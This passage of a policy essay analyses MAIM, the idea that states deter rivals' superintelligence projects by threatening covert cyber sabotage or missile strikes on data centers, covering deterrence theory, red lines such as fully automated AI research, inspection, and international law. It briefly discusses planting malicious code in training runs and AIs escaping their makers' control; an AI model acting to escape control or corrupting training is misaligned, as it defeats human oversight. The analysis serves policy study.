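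Discovery also puts pressure on the intruder to act, because its access may not last. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that American cyber capabilities rarely lasted six months. A government that thought it was about to lose its access might use it, even if it had planned to wait. A victim that understood this would have a reason to shut the intruder out quickly and without warning, but doing so could cause the attack it feared.

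This danger has limits. Governments regularly find foreign spies in their networks and have not gone to war over it. They would probably treat most intrusions at AI developers the same way, at least until they saw these companies as central to national survival.

### Why a strike on a nuclear power would be hard to ignore

An unacknowledged missile strike on a data center in the United States or China would be a hard test of Carson's theory. The great powers he studied mostly fought each other in third countries such as Korea and Spain. A strike at home would be a more direct challenge, and the victim's government could not easily keep it from the public. Employees, neighbors and customers would notice within hours, and commercial satellites would show the damage. Unlike Syria in 2007, the owner of a large commercial data center would have no hidden project to protect by staying silent.

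The number of targets would make concealment even harder. In the model of strikes on computing power discussed earlier, even an early attack would probably have to hit several dozen sites. One explosion might pass for an industrial accident, and a government that wanted to avoid war could describe it as one, but few people would believe that dozens of explosions were accidents.

China's government might find it somewhat easier to play down a single strike, because it controls the press. An American president would face Congress, independent journalists and a company that had to explain the loss to its investors. As Weeks's objection suggests, a president who appeared to do nothing could lose a lot of political support.

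Denying a missile strike might slightly reduce the pressure to retaliate. The evidence would probably resemble that in the third experiment in *Denying the Obvious*, in which a denial had only a small effect. The attacker's nuclear weapons would give the victim a stronger reason for restraint, whether or not the attacker admitted the strike.

The stakes could outweigh both. The victim might conclude that the attacker meant to keep it permanently behind in AI, and that further strikes would follow if it did nothing. Schuessler's objection would then apply in full, because the victim would no longer be willing to accept losing the conflict. The victim's government could far more easily keep hidden interference with a training run from the public, and might want to, since an announcement would reveal that its security was weak and how it detected the interference.

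## Whether a secret threat can deter

Secrecy can spare an attacker some retaliation, but a threat to sabotage an AI project deters a rival government only if that government knows about the threat. However, a state that reveals how it would carry out the sabotage also shows the rival which weakness to repair.

### Why a means of sabotage is hard to reveal

A government can test a missile in full view of its rivals and still have an effective weapon, because defenses take years to build. But secret access to a developer's computers may end within hours of its discovery.

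Suppose a rival would drop a project if it thought sabotage had at least a 60 percent chance of stopping it. Another state has hidden access that gives sabotage an 80 percent chance of success, but the rival doesn't know about the access, puts the chance at 30 percent and goes ahead. If the state reveals the access, the rival closes it, which lowers the chance to 20 percent, and still goes ahead.

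A state can try to be known for sabotage in general while keeping its methods secret, and Stuxnet gave the United States and Israel such a reputation. But to maintain it, a state must carry out new sabotage, and each operation may use up a method. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since both sides would keep strengthening their defenses until no methods were left. A reputation for sabotage also makes deception harder, as in the model by Vićić and colleagues discussed earlier.

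Some weaknesses would take a developer a lot of time and money to fix, even after it learned of them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to move underground easily, and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. But these weaknesses mostly expose a project to missiles and blockades, so they strengthen an overt threat more than a secret one.

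A state could also claim to have sabotaged a project without offering proof. Delaney suggests that China might insert malicious code into American training runs, or merely say that it had, so that the United States would not trust its own models for sensitive work. This is one of the few secret threats that publicity might strengthen, because a developer would struggle to prove that a model was free of malicious code. But a state that made such claims too often would lose credibility, and any proof it offered would help the developer find the code.

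Rendall and colleagues warn that secrecy can also be dangerous, because a government might enter a confrontation unaware that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised it, and both sides would then expect to win. The secret ability could then contribute to a war that it might have prevented if the rival had known about it.

### Deterring by failure and deterring by punishment

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies the standard theory of deterrence to MAIM. Deterrence by denial means persuading a rival that its project will fail. Deterrence by punishment means persuading a rival that even a successful project would leave it worse off, because the other side would respond with measures such as sanctions or attacks on something else the rival values.

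Most rungs of the MAIM ladder are forms of denial, since the attacks aim to disable the AI project itself. The top rung, which includes threats to assets unrelated to AI, is punishment. Strategists often consider denial more stable and less likely to escalate, but it may not deter unless the project is almost certain to fail.

Covert sabotage is better suited to denial than to punishment. A developer that expects its training runs to fail has a reason not to pay for them, whoever is causing the failures. For punishment to work, the target has to know what it is for, and a government that suffers an unexplained power failure can't tell which of its policies it is supposed to change.

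Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence:

- The rival cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line, meaning the act that triggers a response.
- The other side can monitor the red line.
- It can communicate the red line clearly.
- The rival believes it is able to carry out the threat.
- The rival believes it is willing to.
- The threatened loss outweighs what the rival hopes to gain.
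- The rival responds to costs and benefits.

He finds MAIM weak on most of them, but especially on the red lines.

### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have reason to fear both a rival's dominance and the rival losing control of its AI. They add that a capable state can currently disrupt frontier projects easily. They conclude that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that managing this temptation is safer than ignoring it. They want rivals to discuss escalation and red lines, tie the threat of sabotage to particular dangerous activities, and work toward inspections.

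They also set a modest standard for success. Nuclear deterrence has lasted for decades, but MAIM only has to hold back destabilizing projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the ones before it are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
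2. China then attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (60 percent).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. They are one analyst's judgment, but they suggest that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

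### Whether the threatened loss is large enough

One of the earliest objections came from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, who argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* that a state loses its AI program whether it stops the program itself or ignores the threat and is attacked. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, stopping has "essentially the same costs" as being attacked, so the threat gives a state little reason to stop. MIRI adds that an attack may only delay the program, a small loss compared with the prize of global dominance.

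A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the rival and costs 10, and sabotage stops it permanently with probability *q*. Going ahead is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10 and stopping is worth 0, so the rival stops only if *q* is above 90 percent. If it has already spent the 10, continuing costs nothing more, so it continues unless failure is certain.

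Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival is determined to reach superintelligence. States would threaten sabotage mainly against especially risky methods, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The rival could avoid the threat by choosing a less dangerous method. If it refused, it would have to spend heavily on protection.

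The first part of the reply changes the calculation a lot. Suppose the rival can instead run a slower project that costs the same, is worth 40, and will not be attacked. It then gives up the risky project if sabotage has more than a 60 percent chance of success. Punishment also lowers this threshold. The table uses an expected punishment of 40, such as a 10 percent chance of losing 400.

| What the rival faces | Chance of success at which sabotage deters |
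|---|---|
| No alternative project | Above 90% |
| No alternative, and the money already spent | 100% |
| A slower project that nobody will attack | Above 60% |
| No alternative, but an expected punishment of 40 | Above 50% |
| A slower project and an expected punishment of 40 | Above 20% |

The reply works less well if sabotage only causes delay. If sabotage could at most halve the value of the risky project, going ahead would still be worth 50 − 10 = 40, even if sabotage was certain. That is more than the 30 the rival would get from the slower project. Only punishment could then deter the rival, and punishment usually means an overt attack or an open threat of one.

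The limited evidence from war games supports the critics on this point. Abecassis reports that in two series of exercises, players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Development slowed but continued on both sides, and he had not yet seen sabotage or even missile strikes stop it. He acknowledges the sample is small. The players also knew their losses were imaginary, which may have made them more willing to continue than real governments would be.

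A state that makes its threat in secret also can't easily offer its rival a safe alternative. The rival has to know which projects will be left alone, and believe that they will be. If a permitted project suffered an unexplained fault, its developer might conclude that the other state was attacking everything, leaving no reason to choose the slower method.

### Attribution and retaliation

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, knows who launched them and can be confident of hitting back. Wildeford and Delaney doubt any of this would hold for AI, because advanced systems could imitate another country's methods, and a victim might be unable to retaliate, or might try and fail.

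A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation. A first strike pays only if success is worth at least

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is a fixed cost. With D at 1,000 and I at 10, success has to be worth about 122 to justify a strike if π is 90 percent, but 9,100 if π is 10 percent. Weapons that are likely to survive therefore make a first strike very unattractive. The model assumes that the loser of a race to AGI has no such weapons, because the winner dominates it completely. Under that assumption, the loser's threat to retaliate afterwards is worthless.

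MAIM largely avoids this problem because states act earlier, disabling a project when it begins to look like an imminent threat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM therefore doesn't depend on retaliation. They add that it doesn't depend on attribution either, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody could trace the sabotage. They compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

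The reply is sound for deterrence by denial, and it favors covert sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might be too afraid of retaliation to attack an AI project. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A state that expects its sabotage to stay hidden has less retaliation to fear, so its rival has more reason to believe it would act.

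But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. Those attacks do need attribution, because the rival must notice the attack, know who made it and understand why. The rival wouldn't notice hidden degradation. It would notice a visible but anonymous cyberattack but wouldn't know who was responsible, and a developer with several enemies might misjudge which of them it had alarmed. The attacker could privately admit the act to the other government, which would deliver the warning without public humiliation. However, the attacker would probably lose the access it had used and some of its protection from retaliation.

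The comparison with Iran is also less encouraging than it first appears. Repeated attacks left Iran certain that more would come, but it kept enriching uranium anyway.

### Red lines and the time to act

The best-known red line in this debate is fully automated AI research. MIRI quotes Hendrycks as saying that a recursion run by thousands of AI systems would probably take months, and that other states could detect and disrupt it.

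Abecassis thinks this leaves too little margin. If the process went faster than expected, a rival might not identify it in time. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, and developers can make it more capable after training by giving it new tools. Even its developers can't fully predict its abilities.

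The gradual approach he described is already visible. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, discussed earlier, found that AI was accelerating research there, although humans still took part. A government that drew the line at full automation would have to decide how much human involvement would keep a project from crossing it.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat can deter without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have not said how devastating it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. Delaney points out that nobody has specified exactly what would cause a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft near its territory, but Russia is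 probably more careful than it would be if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

Ambiguity can therefore deter, but both examples involve open force by a known opponent. Russia can see NATO's fighters and would know who had shot down its aircraft. If a rival is unsure where the line is and whether anyone has responded to its last step, it can't learn which steps cross the line. The argument for ambiguous red lines works well for overt attacks and claimed cyberattacks, but is weak for hidden sabotage.

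Covert sabotage takes time to prepare and to have an effect. If a recursion took a year, a state might have time to try something else after sabotage failed. If it took a few weeks, only access prepared long before or a missile strike would be fast enough.

Mazarr disputes that there will be a decisive moment in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, his 2026 response to MAIM and its defenders. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single step gives a state complete dominance or gives its rivals a clear reason to attack. If he is right, MAIM would rarely have much to prevent. Sudden progress would be more dangerous but would leave less time to respond. Delaney similarly argues that China might miss a very fast transition, and that a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive lead.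 MAIM therefore makes most sense if the transition takes months or a few years.

### Whether rivals can see each other's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM requires more of spies than they can deliver. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published the reply he wrote with Khoja.

Arnold thinks states will focus too much on chips, computing power and data centers because these are the easiest to watch. New algorithms may matter just as much. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 and had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it. Spying is also provocative, because what a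 state learns about a rival can help it catch up.

Because of these problems, a state might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to superintelligence. It might also miss a new kind of model and not act until it was too late. Arnold fears that each side would want to attack first because it would know the other might attack on poor evidence.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say the problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect their proposals for dialogue and inspection to reduce it. They are right that the problem would exist without MAIM, since a government could panic about a rival's AI even if it had no deterrence policy. But a government that has prepared attacks and announced that it may use them can turn a mistake into a crisis much faster.

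The two methods also differ in how much harm a mistake would do. A state that hides a small fault in a harmless training run wastes some of a company's money and can stop if it discovers the mistake, but a missile strike on the wrong data center can't be undone. Poor visibility is therefore a stronger objection to overt attack than to covert sabotage. It mainly weakens sabotage as a deterrent, because a rival that believes nobody can see its project has little reason to fear interference. The threat also gives the rival a reason to hide the project, and AI Frontiers notes that the rival might spread false information to make its progress look slower.

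### Whether anyone would believe an overt threat

An overt threat avoids most of the problems of secrecy, but the rival may not believe it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND critics' view that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that a state that won the race before being attacked could then prevent the attack. If a rival thinks it can win before an attack comes, the threat gives it a reason to hurry.

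Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments see AI training as normal business and missile strikes on data centers as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also regard the threat of sabotage as self-defense, though whether it qualifies is partly a legal question.

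A state can make its threats more credible by escalating in steps. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might take a new one for a bluff. A series of increasingly serious cyberattacks would be more convincing. Covert methods can play only a small part in this kind of escalation, because the target government has to see every step.

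Some overt threats may not need stating. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an October 2026 interview, Shapira asked Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, whether governments should prepare bombs for data centers that "go rogue". Harris answered that "certain things don't have to be said". Every government already knows that its rivals have missiles, but if a government stayed silent about a secret cyberweapon, its rival would have only a general suspicion.

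### How inspection could replace sabotage and attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular. To threaten a rival for crossing a red line, a state must be able to tell when the rival has crossed it, and that may require inspections. The state could instead threaten assets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but he thinks this would be unprecedented and resemble blackmail.

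He would move the red lines to things that outsiders can monitor more easily, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. This would give more warning but also restrict some harmless and useful AI.

Barnett and Scher's basic requirement is that other states be able to detect and respond to a country's secret attempt to exceed the permitted level of AI within the breakout time, which is how long the attempt would take to succeed. Suppose breakout takes six months, detection takes three, and covert sabotage needs another four to work. Sabotage would then come a month too late, and only a faster, probably overt, attack would succeed. If inspectors cut the detection time to one month, sabotage could work with a month to spare. More time would also let governments talk before anyone attacked.

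Countries can lengthen the breakout time as well. Barnett and Scher suggest dismantling data centers or chip plants, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. As a model for improving visibility, they cite the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance planes over each other's territory. Early agreements could ban data centers in bunkers or on submarines. Limits on hardware may not be enough if an AI that can do research already exists, because a country might then break out with little computing power. The country might have to delete the AI, and other countries would struggle to verify that no copy was left.

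The technology for inspection is not ready. Harris told Shapira that the United States could not yet confidently confirm that China had stopped its AI development. He doubts that the US Senate would ratify a treaty and expects a direct deal between the two presidents after an AI disaster. That is a reason to develop inspection tools beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept inspections. But Iran shut out most inspectors after it was bombed in 2025, which suggests that actual attacks can have the opposite effect.

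An owner that feared attack would have good reason to refuse inspectors, who would learn where its chips were and might be able to interfere with them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. This could ease that fear, though he concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough. With reliable inspection, each side could slow down on condition that the other did too. A violator would then risk restarting the race, a penalty that requires no attack. That risk would deter a country with a small lead much more than one that expected to finish before its rivals could restart.

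An agreement could also remove the need to choose between revealing a means of sabotage and keeping it. Barnett and Scher ask how countries might coordinate to set up ways of disabling each other's projects, and Wildeford and Delaney mention deliberately leaving AI projects vulnerable. If the owner had agreed to keep a particular weakness, the other side could discuss it openly without losing the ability to exploit it. Inspectors would have to check that the owner had not secretly repaired the weakness, and both governments would have to make sure that thieves and terrorists could not use it.

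## Legal grounds and the authority to act

A government may be able to stop a rival's AI project without having the legal right to do so. International law seldom restrains a state that thinks its survival is threatened, but it affects which allies will help, what the victim may do in return, and whether officials prefer to hide their role.

### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two law professors who examined the sabotage of Chinese AI in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, list three exceptions: consent by the target state, authorization by the Security Council, and self-defense.

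Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, so a government could violate it by openly threatening to bomb a rival's data centers, even if it never did so. The threats of kinetic attack in MAIM are about as hard to justify as the attacks themselves. Article 2(4) would not prohibit a threat of sabotage too mild to count as force.

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how literally to read this. *Taming the Doctrine of PreEmption* describes a school of jurists, including Ian Brownlie and Louis Henkin, who allow no force in self-defense until an attack has taken place. They fear that a vaguer rule would invite abuse and let states bypass the Security Council. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor quoted in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, likewise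 considers pre-emptive strikes unlawful unless the Council has authorized them.

The United States and some other governments accept self-defense against an imminent attack, but very few governments accept it against a danger that might arise later. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), by a lawyer who used to help draft American letters to the Security Council, points out that the US government has never adopted a theory of preventive self-defense. Even for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its legal argument was that Iraq had violated a ceasefire whose terms the Council had set.

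If an attack on a training facility has none of these grounds, the law favors the owner. A missile strike on the facility would be an armed attack, and the owner's government could lawfully use force to defend itself.

### The *Caroline* test

The usual test of imminence comes from a small raid in 1837. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) recounts how Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River at night and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying rebels against the Canadian government. The current carried the burning ship over Niagara Falls, and the raid probably killed one American.

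The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the same letter, excerpted in the Squire Law Library's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017), he also required Britain to show that the raiders had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted the rule but not the American account of the facts.

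The facts of the case are poor evidence that a state may strike before its enemy does, though lawyers often cite it as proof. By the time of the raid, the rebels had occupied Canadian territory and were shelling the mainland from it. Craig Forcese, whose book Waxman reviews, considers the raid an effort to weaken an attack that was already weeks old. Waxman agrees and admits that he too has mistakenly cited the case as support for striking first.

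Read strictly, Webster's formula rules out almost any attack on a training facility, because a run that lasts months leaves time to deliberate. Waxman and Forcese think the formula allows for more flexible standards. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026) argues that lawyers should focus on whether force is necessary rather than on whether the threat is imminent. This could help a state that had only a brief chance to stop a grave danger, but the state would still have to show that nothing short of force would work.

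### Whether training a model could be an armed attack

Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as a use of force or an imminent armed attack against the United States. They discuss AI development in general, and a project that aimed at superintelligence might seem more threatening. But training a model harms nobody outside the facility, so a claim of self-defense would depend on what the developer intended to do with the model.

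A state would have its strongest claim to self-defense against a government that had decided to attack and was training the AI it needed to do so. Some lawyers consider an attack imminent once the defender is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. On that view, the state might be able to act before the training run ended, even though the rival could not yet use the model. However, it would need evidence that the rival had decided to attack, and a large data center is evidence only of the ability to do so.

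The fear that a developer will lose control of its AI fits self-defense even less well. Such a loss could be more dangerous than a deliberate attack, since it might threaten every country. But the law of self-defense addresses armed attacks, and a company that accidentally loses control in a reckless experiment has not decided to attack anyone.

Governments can interpret imminence very broadly. On March 10, 2026, the United States sent the Security Council a letter defending its new war on Iran. According to McBrien (2026), in *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*, the United States called the attacks necessary and proportionate and said they also served the collective self-defense of Israel. It argued that any judgment of imminence must take account of decades of Iranian conduct, and listed hostile acts going back to 1979.

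Just Security rejects this reasoning, since old wrongs do not give a country a permanent right to attack. Shortly before the war, the US secretary of state said that Iran was not enriching uranium. If other governments accepted the American argument, a long rivalry could make almost any AI project look like an imminent threat. Spain, and at first Britain, restricted military cooperation with the United States because they considered the war illegal.

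A state could also claim that it was already at war. Two scholars discussed by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defended Israel's June 2025 attack by arguing that an armed conflict with Iran was under way, so Israel needed no new justification. Just Security points out that a similar American claim confuses the rules for fighting a war with the rules for starting one. Two powers that had been sabotaging each other's AI projects for years might still be tempted to use the argument, because either could present a missile strike as a continuation of an existing conflict.

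### What the Security Council decided about Osirak

The closest precedent for an attack on a training facility is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Twelve days later, UN Security Council *Resolution 487* strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats of them. All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favor (UN Security Council voting record).

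According to Just Security, the United States explained that there was no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's ability to injure or even destroy another is not enough to justify force in self-defense. A rival could make the same argument about a training facility, however powerful the model might become.

The resolution also recognized the right of Iraq and all other states to develop technology for peaceful purposes. It noted that Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, which the IAEA considered satisfactory, and that Israel had not joined. AI has no comparable inspection system, so an AI developer could not point to a clean record as Iraq did, nor could a rival accuse it of breaking the system's rules.

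The Council said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it set no amount and imposed no sanctions on Israel. A government that expected the same treatment might accept condemnation in return for a few years' delay.

### When cyber sabotage counts as force

States have often sabotaged one another in peacetime. Corn and Jensen find no rule that makes cyber sabotage unlawful in itself, just as none forbids espionage as such. The legality of cyber sabotage depends on its effects and the saboteur's intent.

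Lawyers commonly judge whether a cyberattack is a use of force by comparing its effects with those of a physical attack. Many argue that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed machines, but Corn and Jensen note that no state has said so. They think corrupting an AI system's training data is unlikely to qualify as one. An attack that shut down a data center for months without breaking anything is harder to classify. The Dutch government has said it cannot rule out treating very serious economic damage as force, but governments have not agreed on this.

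Sabotage that falls short of force can still be unlawful intervention, which the International Court of Justice defines as coercion in matters a state is entitled to decide for itself. A country's technology policy seems to be such a matter, although this is less clear if the target is a private company's project.

The harder question is whether the sabotage is coercive. Corn and Jensen look at the result the saboteur intends, such as dictating another government's actions or depriving it of a protected right. A hidden fault that delays one model may do neither. The case for coercion is much stronger if the saboteur wants the rival's government to abandon its AI policy. This is a problem for MAIM, which uses limited attacks as warnings, because the message that makes sabotage useful for deterrence also makes it look more like unlawful intervention.

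The table applies these rules to a training facility.

| Act | Use of force? | Unlawful intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on the project | No | Usually not |
| Corrupting data or slowing a run | Unlikely | Depends on the intended result |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably | Yes, if it coerces the government |
| Bombing or missile strike | Yes | Yes, if it coerces the government |

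Corn and Jensen conclude that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI through carefully designed cyber operations without breaking international law, though they do not advocate it. Their conclusion depends on whether sovereignty is a separate rule that such operations can violate, which is disputed. The British government has said that no such rule forbids cyber operations that are neither force nor intervention. France and many legal scholars disagree, and think that a cyber operation that causes damage in another country can violate its sovereignty even without coercion. If they are right, much of the sabotage that Corn and Jensen consider lawful would need a legal justification.

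### Countermeasures

A state can sometimes excuse an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure, meaning a response to another state's earlier breach of the law. The standard rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by a UN body of legal experts. A countermeasure has to meet several conditions:

- The target state has already broken an obligation to the state that responds.
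- The response does not involve force.
- Its purpose is to make the target stop the breach or repair the harm, not to punish it.
- It is in proportion to the injury.
- Its effects are reversible, as far as possible.

The first condition, that the other state has acted unlawfully, is the main obstacle. Corn and Jensen think that AI research is in most cases not an unlawful act against another state, so it would not justify countermeasures. If a rival had sabotaged the state's own AI projects, the state could take countermeasures, but only to make the rival stop or pay for the damage. It could not use the incident to justify ending the rival's AI program. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures because it wrongly believes its rival has broken the law does so at its own risk and may have to answer for its own conduct.

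A government might argue that a reckless AI project breaches the host country's duty not to let activities on its territory harm other countries. But under the draft articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs. A duty to take reasonable precautions could apply earlier, and a developer that ignored obvious dangers might breach it. However, countries have not agreed on what precautions AI requires.

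The other conditions also limit what a saboteur could do. Slowing a training run may be reversible, but destroying chips or the only copy of a model's weights is not, and the commission warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. The state also remains bound by its obligations to third countries. If China had a valid complaint against the United States and sabotaged an American company's data center in the UAE, the complaint would not excuse a breach of China's obligations to the UAE.

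### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity without an earlier breach by the other state, so necessity is the legal ground that best fits the fear of losing control of AI. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that helped to cause the danger cannot plead necessity.

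An AI that might escape its makers' control would threaten an essential interest of every country, and an attack on it might protect the people of the country that built it. But the attacker would have to prove that the danger was imminent, when experts disagree about whether it exists, and that warnings, negotiations and sanctions could not work. The owner might reply that its AI program was itself an essential interest, because its economy or defense depended on it.

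The condition about causing the danger would be especially awkward for the United States or China. Each has companies racing to build the same kind of AI, and each could say that competition from the other had forced its own developers to hurry. A country with no frontier AI program would have a stronger claim but probably less ability to carry out an attack.

Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of peremptory norms, the most fundamental rules of international law. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. A plea of necessity could therefore cover sabotage below the level of force, but is unlikely to cover a missile attack. Even a state whose plea succeeded might owe compensation for the damage.

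### How secrecy weakens a legal defense

A state that uses force in self-defense must report it to the Security Council immediately. A government that secretly destroyed a rival's chips could not meet this duty without revealing its role. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice said that failing to report may indicate that the state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defense. The state that used force also bears the burden of justifying it, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

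Reporting an attack does not make it lawful, and governments word their reports carefully. In its letter about its 2025 attack on Iran, Israel described an imminent threat to its existence but did not expressly claim self-defense or mention Article 51, according to another Just Security article. Such a letter still gives other states an argument they can examine and reject, whereas they cannot judge covert sabotage until somebody exposes it.

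Countermeasures have a similar problem, because a state must first call on the other to stop its unlawful conduct, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. The International Law Commission says the other state should have a chance to answer and reconsider. In urgent cases, such as freezing assets before their owner can move them, the injured state may skip the announcement and the offer, but the Commission's articles do not waive the initial demand.

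A warning could ruin an act of cyber sabotage by prompting the developer to look for the intruder. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that a state responding to a covert cyber intrusion need not always give notice before it acts. If other governments accept this, covert countermeasures will be easier to justify, but they would still have to respond to an earlier breach of international law.

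A government is legally responsible for hackers who act on its instructions, even in secret, and a series of small acts can together amount to a breach. But secrecy makes responsibility harder to prove. UN Security Council Resolution 487 based Iraq's right to redress partly on Israel's acknowledgment of its 1981 raid on Iraq's reactor. The Council passed no such resolution after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 without claiming responsibility.

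The political scientist Michael Poznansky argues that states choose secrecy partly because they lack a plausible legal ground for intervening openly. In *Feigning Compliance* (2019) and a later book, he writes that American leaders became reluctant to break the rule against intervention openly once the UN Charter and other treaties had established it. They were more willing to intervene overtly if they could plausibly claim self-defense, the approval of an international body, or another legal ground. Otherwise they tended to act covertly, as at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, to avoid charges of hypocrisy and damage to their credibility.

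Poznansky's theory predicts that a state would rather sabotage a training facility covertly than attack it overtly, because an overt attack has little legal support. A state that wanted to avoid escalation, the motive Carson emphasizes, would make the same choice. But Poznansky studied attempts to overthrow governments during the Cold War, when the United States wanted to appear more law-abiding than the Soviet Union. In 2026, the United States attacked Iran openly on legal grounds that many scholars reject, so a weak legal case does not always lead a government to act covertly.

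### Self-defense or coercion

An attack's legality does not settle whether other governments and peoples would accept it as justified. Rehman and his RAND colleagues object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote this criticism and reply that such threats are self-defense rather than aggression. In their view, a state seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, while a state threatening sabotage is trying to keep some balance of power. They suggest that pursuing such dominance could be considered an act of war.

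This overstates today's law. A state may become stronger than its neighbors without attacking them, and the unanimous vote on Osirak shows that governments gave little weight to fear of a future weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja write that powerful states will see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But even the broader reading of Article 51 requires an imminent armed attack, which is different from an imminent threat in this sense.

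Their moral argument is stronger. A government that waited for an armed attack might have no means of defense left, and expecting it to rely on its rival's promises would be unreasonable. They also observe that fully automated AI research would give even a state's allies good reason to worry. A danger to everyone justifies outside interference better than one country's fear of losing its lead does.

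But the RAND objection still partly holds. A threat can be both defensive and coercive, and it is unilateral if the state making it decides alone which projects are too dangerous. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, any government could claim self-defense. Russia or China, for example, could use that claim to justify sabotaging an American company that sincerely intended to use its AI for medicine.

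The law on force could still change, since it depends partly on what states do and what they accept from others. Just Security warns that the war on Iran has already set a precedent that other states may use to weaken the ban on force. If the ban were loosened for AI, governments would also use the looser rule for other purposes. Arquilla notes that Napoleon and Hitler both justified invading Russia as preventive war.

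### Who could authorize an attack

The United Nations Security Council has the widest powers. It can act against any "threat to the peace", so it would not have to find that an armed attack was imminent. The Charter lets it order measures such as cutting trade and communications, and authorize military force if these are inadequate. Authorization by the Council would give an attack on a training facility a clear legal basis and put the decision in the hands of more than one country.

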